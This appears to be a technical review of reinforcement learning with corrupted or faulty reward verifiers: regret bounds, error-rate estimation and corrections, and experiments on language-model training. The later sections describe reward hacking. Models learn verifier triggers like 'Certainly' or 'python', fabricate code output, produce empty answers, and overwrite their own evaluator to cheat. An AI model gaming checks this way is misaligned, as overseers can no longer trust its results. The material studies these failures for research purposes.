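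1. In the first world, nothing is corrupt, A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%. Each try of B costs 0.1, so the learner tries B at most 10R times on average.
2. In the second world, B succeeds 70% of the time, but whenever the learner tries it, the adversary lowers its success rate to 50%.
3. The learner sees the same data in both worlds, so it again tries B at most 10R times. The adversary needs a total corruption of only 0.2 × 10R = 2R.
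4. The learner now loses 0.1 in nearly every round.

With a million rounds and R = 1,000, a corruption of 2,000 causes a regret of about 99,000. So no learner can guarantee a regret of order √T + C against an adaptive adversary without knowing C. A weak adversary would need far more corruption to do this, because it has to plan the alteration to B in every round, and the planned alterations add up to 200,000.

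Ye and colleagues accept this limit and give uncertainty weighting a preset tolerance. If C is at most the tolerance, then even against an adaptive adversary the regret is of order √T plus the tolerance, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. Above the tolerance, their theorem gives only a bound of order T, which any learner satisfies. This bound alone doesn't prove that the learner fails, but the two-worlds example shows that any learner with regret of order √T on clean data can fail once C is a small multiple of √T.

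A tolerance of √T is the natural choice because it adds no more to the regret bound than the ordinary regret does. For a million rounds, the bound is then about 2,000. A tolerance of 100,000 would raise it to 101,000, even if nobody tampered with the data. Lykouris and colleagues describe a similar fixed tolerance for tabular problems of up to √(T/(SA)) corrupted episodes, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 state-action pairs and a million steps, this allows 100 corrupted episodes.

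The table compares the bounds for T = 1,000,000 and C = 500, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. Lykouris and colleagues count corrupted episodes, while the others add up the sizes of the changes.

| Method | Adversary | Regret bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel learners (Lykouris and colleagues) | Weak | (1 + C)√T + C² | 751,000 |
| Resampled policies, corrupt rewards only (Chen and colleagues) | Weak | √T + C | 1,500 |
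| Policy elimination (Chen and colleagues) | Adaptive | √T + C² | 251,000 |
| Tested guesses (Wei and colleagues) | Weak | √T + C | 1,500 |
| Preset tolerance of √T (Ye and colleagues) | Adaptive | 2√T, if C is at most √T | 2,000 |

Ye and colleagues also point out that their weighted learner can be used in Wei and colleagues' method, which compares copies of a learning algorithm. The combination needs no preset tolerance and extends the √T + C bound to nonlinear problems, but it protects only against a weak adversary.

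### Stored data without full coverage

An offline learner can't test a guess by collecting more data. Zhang and colleagues proved that, unless the dataset covers every part of the problem, no offline learner can adapt to an unknown corruption rate ε. A small example shows why:

1. A dataset holds 99,000 tries of A, half of them successful, and 1,000 tries of B, all successful.
2. In one world the data are clean, so B really does succeed every time. A learner that works well on clean data must choose B.
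3. In another world B always fails, and an attacker has falsified all 1,000 of its records, which is 1% of the dataset.
4. The records are identical in both worlds, so the learner chooses B again and loses 0.5 per round compared with A.

A larger dataset with the same proportions would not help the learner decide. The learner could disregard B's records and choose A if it knew that the attacker could falsify 1% of the data (ε = 0.01), or safely choose B if it knew that ε was zero. A pessimistic learner decides by subtracting an allowance from the estimated value of poorly covered actions, and it needs ε to set that allowance.

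If the learner were online, the second world would be much harder to maintain, because the learner would keep trying B and the attacker would have to falsify the record of every new failure.

Full coverage removes the need for pessimism. If every action makes up at least a share ξ of the data, an attacker can falsify at most a share ε/ξ of any action's records. With ε = 1% and ξ = 10%, that is 10% of them. When actions share features, ξ measures how well the data cover the least represented combination of features. Zhang and colleagues show that a robust learner then has an error of order

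(σ + H) H² ε / ξ

where σ is the size of the reward noise and H is the number of steps per episode. More data can't remove this error. If ε exceeds ξ, the attacker can replace all the data on the least represented combination, and the guarantee disappears.

Full coverage is hard to achieve, since a hospital's records probably contain few examples of treatments that doctors know to be harmful. Ye's offline weighting method needs less coverage, which is consistent with the impossibility result because the learner is given C.

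### Estimating the error rates

Inversion requires the individual error rates, not just a limit on the total. A learner can sometimes estimate them from the observed rewards alone. Wang and colleagues collect repeated reward readings for each state and action, treat the most common reading as the true reward, and count how often the others differ from it. They update the resulting matrix of error rates as data arrive and use it to correct the rewards.

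Like the distributional reward critic, the method requires each state and action to have a fixed true reward. Otherwise, the learner can't distinguish an unreliable sensor from an action that sometimes succeeds.

Even with fixed rewards, an estimate from only a few readings tends to understate the sensor's error rate, because the majority reading is taken as the truth even when it is false. If a binary sensor is wrong 30% of the time, the estimate averages 21% with three readings per state and action, and 25% with five. It approaches 30% as readings accumulate. In Atari games, the same screen may rarely come up twice, so Wang and colleagues treated neighbouring frames as the same state.

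With an estimated matrix, the five-game totals were 18,656, 10,080 and 11,185 at noise levels of 10%, 30% and 70%. The total was 18% lower than with the known matrix at 30% noise and 13% lower at 70%. At 10% noise it was 7% higher, which may be due to chance.

A labelled calibration set can be used to estimate a sensor's error rates even when true rewards are random. The designer tests the sensor on cases whose outcomes are already known and counts its mistakes, as El Mansouri and colleagues did with correct and deliberately spoiled answers. If the designer tests each sensor on n successes and n failures, uncertainty in the four error rates adds about 0.40/n to the variance of the estimated difference between A and B. Even with unlimited ordinary data, keeping the standard error at 0.05 requires an n of about 160, or 640 test cases in all.

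Checking the true outcomes of 196 tries of each action, or 392 in all, would separate A and B equally well without any correction. A calibration set is therefore most useful when test cases are easy to obtain or when one sensor serves many actions, as a language model's verifier does. Its cases must also resemble those in training, or the measured rates will be wrong.

Rechecking a random sample of the verifier's current decisions avoids that mismatch, and can also track changes in the error rate as the model's answers change. Cai and colleagues recheck only rejected answers, which lets them estimate ρ1. To estimate ρ0, they would also have to recheck some accepted answers.

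Small samples make these estimates noisy. In the earlier example, the second verifier overturned 14 of 62 rechecked rejections, which gave a ρ1 of 26%. The range within one standard error is about 21% to 30%, so averaging over several updates is sensible. Wrongly accepted answers matter less here. If 40 of the 400 accepted answers were wrong, ρ1 would rise only to 28%. A larger sample would reduce the noise, but not the effect of the second verifier's own mistakes.

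### Training with deliberately wrong rates

When Cai and colleagues trained with deliberately wrong rates, the forward correction was almost unaffected, and the backward correction did worse only when the assumed rates were too high. But this was a mild test of the backward correction. The true rates were ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, and they varied one assumed rate at a time by up to 0.1 up or down, so the assumed J ranged from 0.6 to 0.8 when the true value was 0.7. The average gap between the corrected rewards for right and wrong answers stayed between 0.88 and 1.17, when it should have been 1. Since all answers had the same error rates, no setting in the test could make wrong answers earn more than right ones on average.

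The learner that took B's ρ0 as 0.25 chose the wrong action because the mistake affected only B. If A had the same sensor as B, the same mistake would give corrected rates of 69% for A and 62% for B, both too high but in the right order.

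## When errors depend on what the agent does

A verifier's error rates are averages over the answers a model currently writes. Suppose a verifier accepts any wrong answer that contains the word "clearly", and 5% of a model's wrong answers contain it. The false-positive rate ρ0 is then 5%. If the model learns to put "clearly" in every answer, ρ0 rises to 100% even though the verifier has not changed, and a correction that still uses 5% is badly wrong.

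*Random* errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, as in the noise channel. *Input-tied* errors depend on the question, for example when its answer key is wrong. *Exploitable* false positives depend on some feature of the answer that the model can learn to produce. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error affects training more than the error rate does.

### Random errors and the sign of J

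Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model how GRPO changes a model's answers to a single question. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong. If there is one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η J [p(1 − p)]² / σ

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's marks. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is negative, they take over, and if J is zero, nothing changes on average.

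As long as J is positive, noise changes only the speed of learning in this model. With both error rates at 25%, J is 0.5, and a learner that is right half the time improves at half the normal speed. Noise slows the final stage of training more. The share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t² with a perfect verifier, but only as 1/t if the verifier gives any false negatives. With false negatives, cutting the remaining errors tenfold therefore means training for ten times as long, instead of about three times.

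Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows averages over five runs.

| ρ0 | ρ1 | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
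| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction correctly, and even a slightly negative J ruined the model. But training lasted only two passes through the data, and the noisy runs had not caught up by then, so the claim that they would eventually reach the same accuracy remains a prediction.

At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their results on late training, but in those results it is false negatives that slow the final stage. The σ in their formula offers a better explanation. At 12.8% accuracy, σ is about 0.19 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.44 when they are all false positives. GRPO divides by σ, so the model should at first learn more than twice as fast with false negatives.

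Other experiments also found that models can tolerate many random errors. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B still learned well when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, but learned nothing at 50%, where J is zero. However, Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with 30% of rewards flipped. J was 0.4, which in theory should only have slowed learning.

The effect of flipped rewards also depends on how the flips are spread. According to the survey, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped every reward in up to 15% of answer groups, and the best validation score stayed within two points of training without noise. Flipping 10% of individual answers lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that many groups contain only wrong answers. If every reward in such a group flips, the rewards are still equal, so the group has no effect on the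 GRPO update. If each reward in a group of eight has a 10% chance of flipping, 57% of these all-wrong groups will have at least one false success. A lone false success gets an advantage of 2.6, which makes the update much noisier.

### The covariance that a correction leaves behind

The forward and backward corrections for language-model training assume that errors are random. Cai and colleagues derive what is left over when they are not. Let G be the gradient of an answer's log-probability, w the weight that the correction gives the answer, and R its true reward. Then

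E[wG | R] = E[w | R] × E[G | R] + Cov(w, G | R)

The theory behind the corrections accounts for the first term. The covariance is zero when errors are random, but not when the verifier tends to accept a kind of wrong answer that the model can learn to produce more often.

Suppose a model writes three kinds of answer to a question and has one adjustable parameter for each kind. The verifier accepts all correct answers and any wrong answer that contains the word "clearly". The policy gradient for each parameter is the share of answers of that kind multiplied by the difference between their reward and the average reward.

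| Kind of answer | Share | True reward | Mark | Corrected reward | True gradient | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, without "clearly" | 40% | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Wrong, with "clearly" | 10% | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

One in five wrong answers contains the word, so ρ0 is 0.2, ρ1 is 0 and J is 0.8. The backward correction uses exactly these rates, and the average corrected reward equals the model's true accuracy of 0.5. Yet the update makes wrong answers with "clearly" more likely when it should make them less likely. The covariance term, enlarged by 1/J, accounts for the difference of 0.10 in each of the last two rows.

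No other values of ρ0 and ρ1 would fix this, because correct answers and wrong answers containing "clearly" get the same mark. Separate error rates for answers containing the word wouldn't help either. The verifier accepts all of those answers, so J is zero for them and the noise can't be inverted.

Cai and colleagues' corrections did well in a test where the false-negative rate depended on the answer's format, but the test had no false positives that the model could exploit. The researchers decided each flip by hashing the question's source, the correct answer and the model's response into a number that looks random, so the model couldn't learn which wordings would produce a favourable number. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested either correction against exploitable false positives.

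### Wrong answer keys

For a question with a wrong answer key, ρ1 is 1 and J is −ρ0, which is negative whenever the model sometimes gives the answer in the key. If 10% of keys are wrong, the average J may still be well above zero, so a correction based on average rates doesn't account for the questions where J is negative.

This would explain why, in Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the forward correction failed on keys drawn from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi report that average scores across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Even the all-wrong condition was not pure noise, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Rechecking the keys was the only remedy that worked.

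The damage grew steadily with the number of wrong keys. One reason may be that each key rewards a different wrong answer. A model can memorise these answers one by one, but it doesn't learn from them a habit that earns false rewards on every question.

### False positives a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately built errors of this kind into a verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can generate unlimited new examples and check every answer. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then added one error at a time.

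| Verifier's error | What the model learned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | To avoid the format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in English | To answer in Chinese (Qwen), or to confuse the language detector with repeated words (OLMo) | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | To get close | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | To start with the word and mostly reason correctly | Plateau |
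| Accepts any answer containing "python" | To write code and make up its output | Collapse |

False negatives mainly delayed learning, even when the verifier rejected nearly all correct answers at first. The model could still earn rewards by being correct in some other way. Rejecting every answer to a category of questions would be worse, because the model could not learn from those questions.

Gupta and Joshi report that the false positives lowered final accuracy from 85.6% with a perfect verifier to 64.3% when the word "Certainly" earned a reward and to 0.6% when "python" did.

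J explains the plateaus but not the collapse. When the verifier accepted near misses, ρ0 rose to almost 1 by about step 50, which left J close to zero. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so learning stalled. The verifier that rewarded "python" also accepted every correct answer, so ρ1 was 0 and J was 1 − ρ0, which can't be negative. By the rule for random errors, accuracy should have risen or stalled. It fell because the rule's assumption that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward didn't hold. The rewarded ones shared a habit of writing code the model couldn't run, and this habit replaced the step-by-step arithmetic that produced correct answers.

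Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of answers that contain the trigger. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the others and negative if they tend to be worse. They repeated the experiment with many three-word triggers and found that the outcome depended on the conditional advantage and on how common the trigger was before training:

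- Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse.
- Common triggers with a positive one usually led to a plateau.
- Rare triggers with a positive one could spread alongside correct answers and also cause a plateau.
- Rare triggers with a negative one faded away and did little harm.

A low error rate at the start therefore doesn't guarantee safety. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct answer. The new verifier made fewer errors at first, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suspect that it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

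Models also learn to exploit triggers that nobody planted. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier was a language model that tended to approve answers opening with certain stock phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to earn rewards with empty answers.

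### Why a filter may miss them

Filtering works when false data are rare, but the model produces more of them as it learns what earns a reward. Suppose a batch has 256 answers, 20% of them correct, and the trigger appears in 5% of the wrong ones. About 10 of the 256 marks (4%) are false. If accuracy then falls to 0.6% and every wrong answer contains the trigger, about 254 of the 256 marks are false.

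By then, all the marks are 1, so there are no extreme rewards to trim. A filter such as SEVER, which flags samples that pull the fit in an unusual direction, would be more likely to delete the two correct answers than the 254 wrong ones. A repair method would have learned what normal data look like from mostly false examples. Egashira and colleagues did not test filters, so this is an inference from their results. A filter might still help early in training, while the trigger is rare, if something else about the answers distinguishes them.

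A method that doesn't depend on rarity may do better. Gupta and Joshi report that Wu and Tang (2026) used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies shortcuts, then reduced the advantage of answers that showed the pattern. In a coding task where the model could overwrite its own evaluator, the share of answers in which it cheated fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, but the share of problems it solved rose from 1.2% to only 12.0%.

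### How often a trusted check is needed

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this at one step in ten was enough that learning that had plateaued was only delayed. With the "python" trigger, infrequent replacement slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it required the perfect verifier at every second step. Training lasted 500 steps with 256 answers each, so the perfect verifier would have to mark about 12,800 answers on the first schedule and 64,000 on the second.

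Even with the checks, the model usually kept using the trigger, but it learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the model learned only from the trusted steps. This protection might disappear if the developer stopped the trusted checks too early, because the faulty verifier would no longer penalise wrong answers.

A bandit learner needs far fewer checks, on the order of log T, because it can ignore every unchecked reward. The language models in these experiments also learned from unchecked rewards, so the trusted steps had to reverse the effects of the unchecked ones. Not training on unchecked rewards would avoid this, but the model would then learn nothing between checks.

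Another option is to repair the verifier once someone finds a trigger. In a study by Li, Wu and Liu that the survey covers, retraining a language-model verifier on known triggers cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But when the researchers searched again, they found new triggers that fooled the retrained verifiers 8.75% to 31% of the time.

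### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Many faulty verifiers do no serious harm. In one study from the survey, incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the training rewards but did not change accuracy on new problems. The number of false positives did not grow over 800 training steps. In another study, the models could overwrite their own tests, but only two of eight learned to do so without first seeing examples of cheating.

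Improving a verifier can also bring surprisingly little. One verifier that was much more accurate than a standard rule-based checker raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. Accuracy still matters, however. In a comparison of language-model verifiers, those with an accuracy of 92% or more improved the model in training, while those at 81% or less made it worse. Even *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, by Plesner and colleagues, reports that training with a small language model as verifier stalled at a score of 0.704, compared with 0.871 with a larger one.

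Some apparent contradictions between studies arise because they examine different kinds of error. Lv et al. and Plesner et al. found that training tolerates random flips, while Zhu and Kang found that wrong answer keys do lasting harm. Random flips slow learning on every question, but a learner trained on a wrong key learns the wrong answer to that particular question.

Differences in training explain some of the rest. Gupta and Joshi note that random flips lowered the accuracy of El Mansouri and colleagues' models by up to 30.7 points, far more than in most other studies. Those models were trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty, which makes the final accuracy depend on J. They were also trained without clipping, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

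It is less clear which property of a verifier developers should improve first. Plesner and colleagues recommend precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Rad and colleagues recommend J, although in their experiment false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Neither measure is enough for exploitable errors, because both can be high before the model finds the trigger.

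### The dispute over random rewards

A reward chosen at random does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so J is zero and training should achieve nothing on average. Yet Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

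Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations. Shao and colleagues attribute the result to clipping. Without it, random rewards would produce an average update of zero, but clipping limits some changes more than others, which may reinforce what the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics.

Wu and colleagues think Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 benchmark. Given 60% of the text of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training might then help it recall memorised answers. On a benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

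Chen, Li and colleagues argue that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains. They found that other strong models can gain too, so they attribute the result to the strength of the model. The three groups used different models, prompts and clipping settings, and the survey treats the question as open.

If random rewards can raise a score by 21 points, a gain on MATH-500 with a Qwen2.5-Math model is weak evidence that a reward or a correction works. Two of the four models that Cai and colleagues trained were Qwen2.5-Math models, and MATH-500 was one of their six benchmarks. Their comparisons between methods are more reliable than the total gains, since every method started from the same model. Egashira and colleagues avoided the problem by generating new sums, but their task was much simpler.

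Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The choice of model can matter a lot. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random flips that Qwen2.5-7B withstood, but in a different experiment it resisted cheating even after being trained on examples of cheating, unlike two Qwen models of similar size. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. The survey found no training studies of agents that carry out long tasks with tools, though audits have shown that the checkers for such tasks can be fooled.
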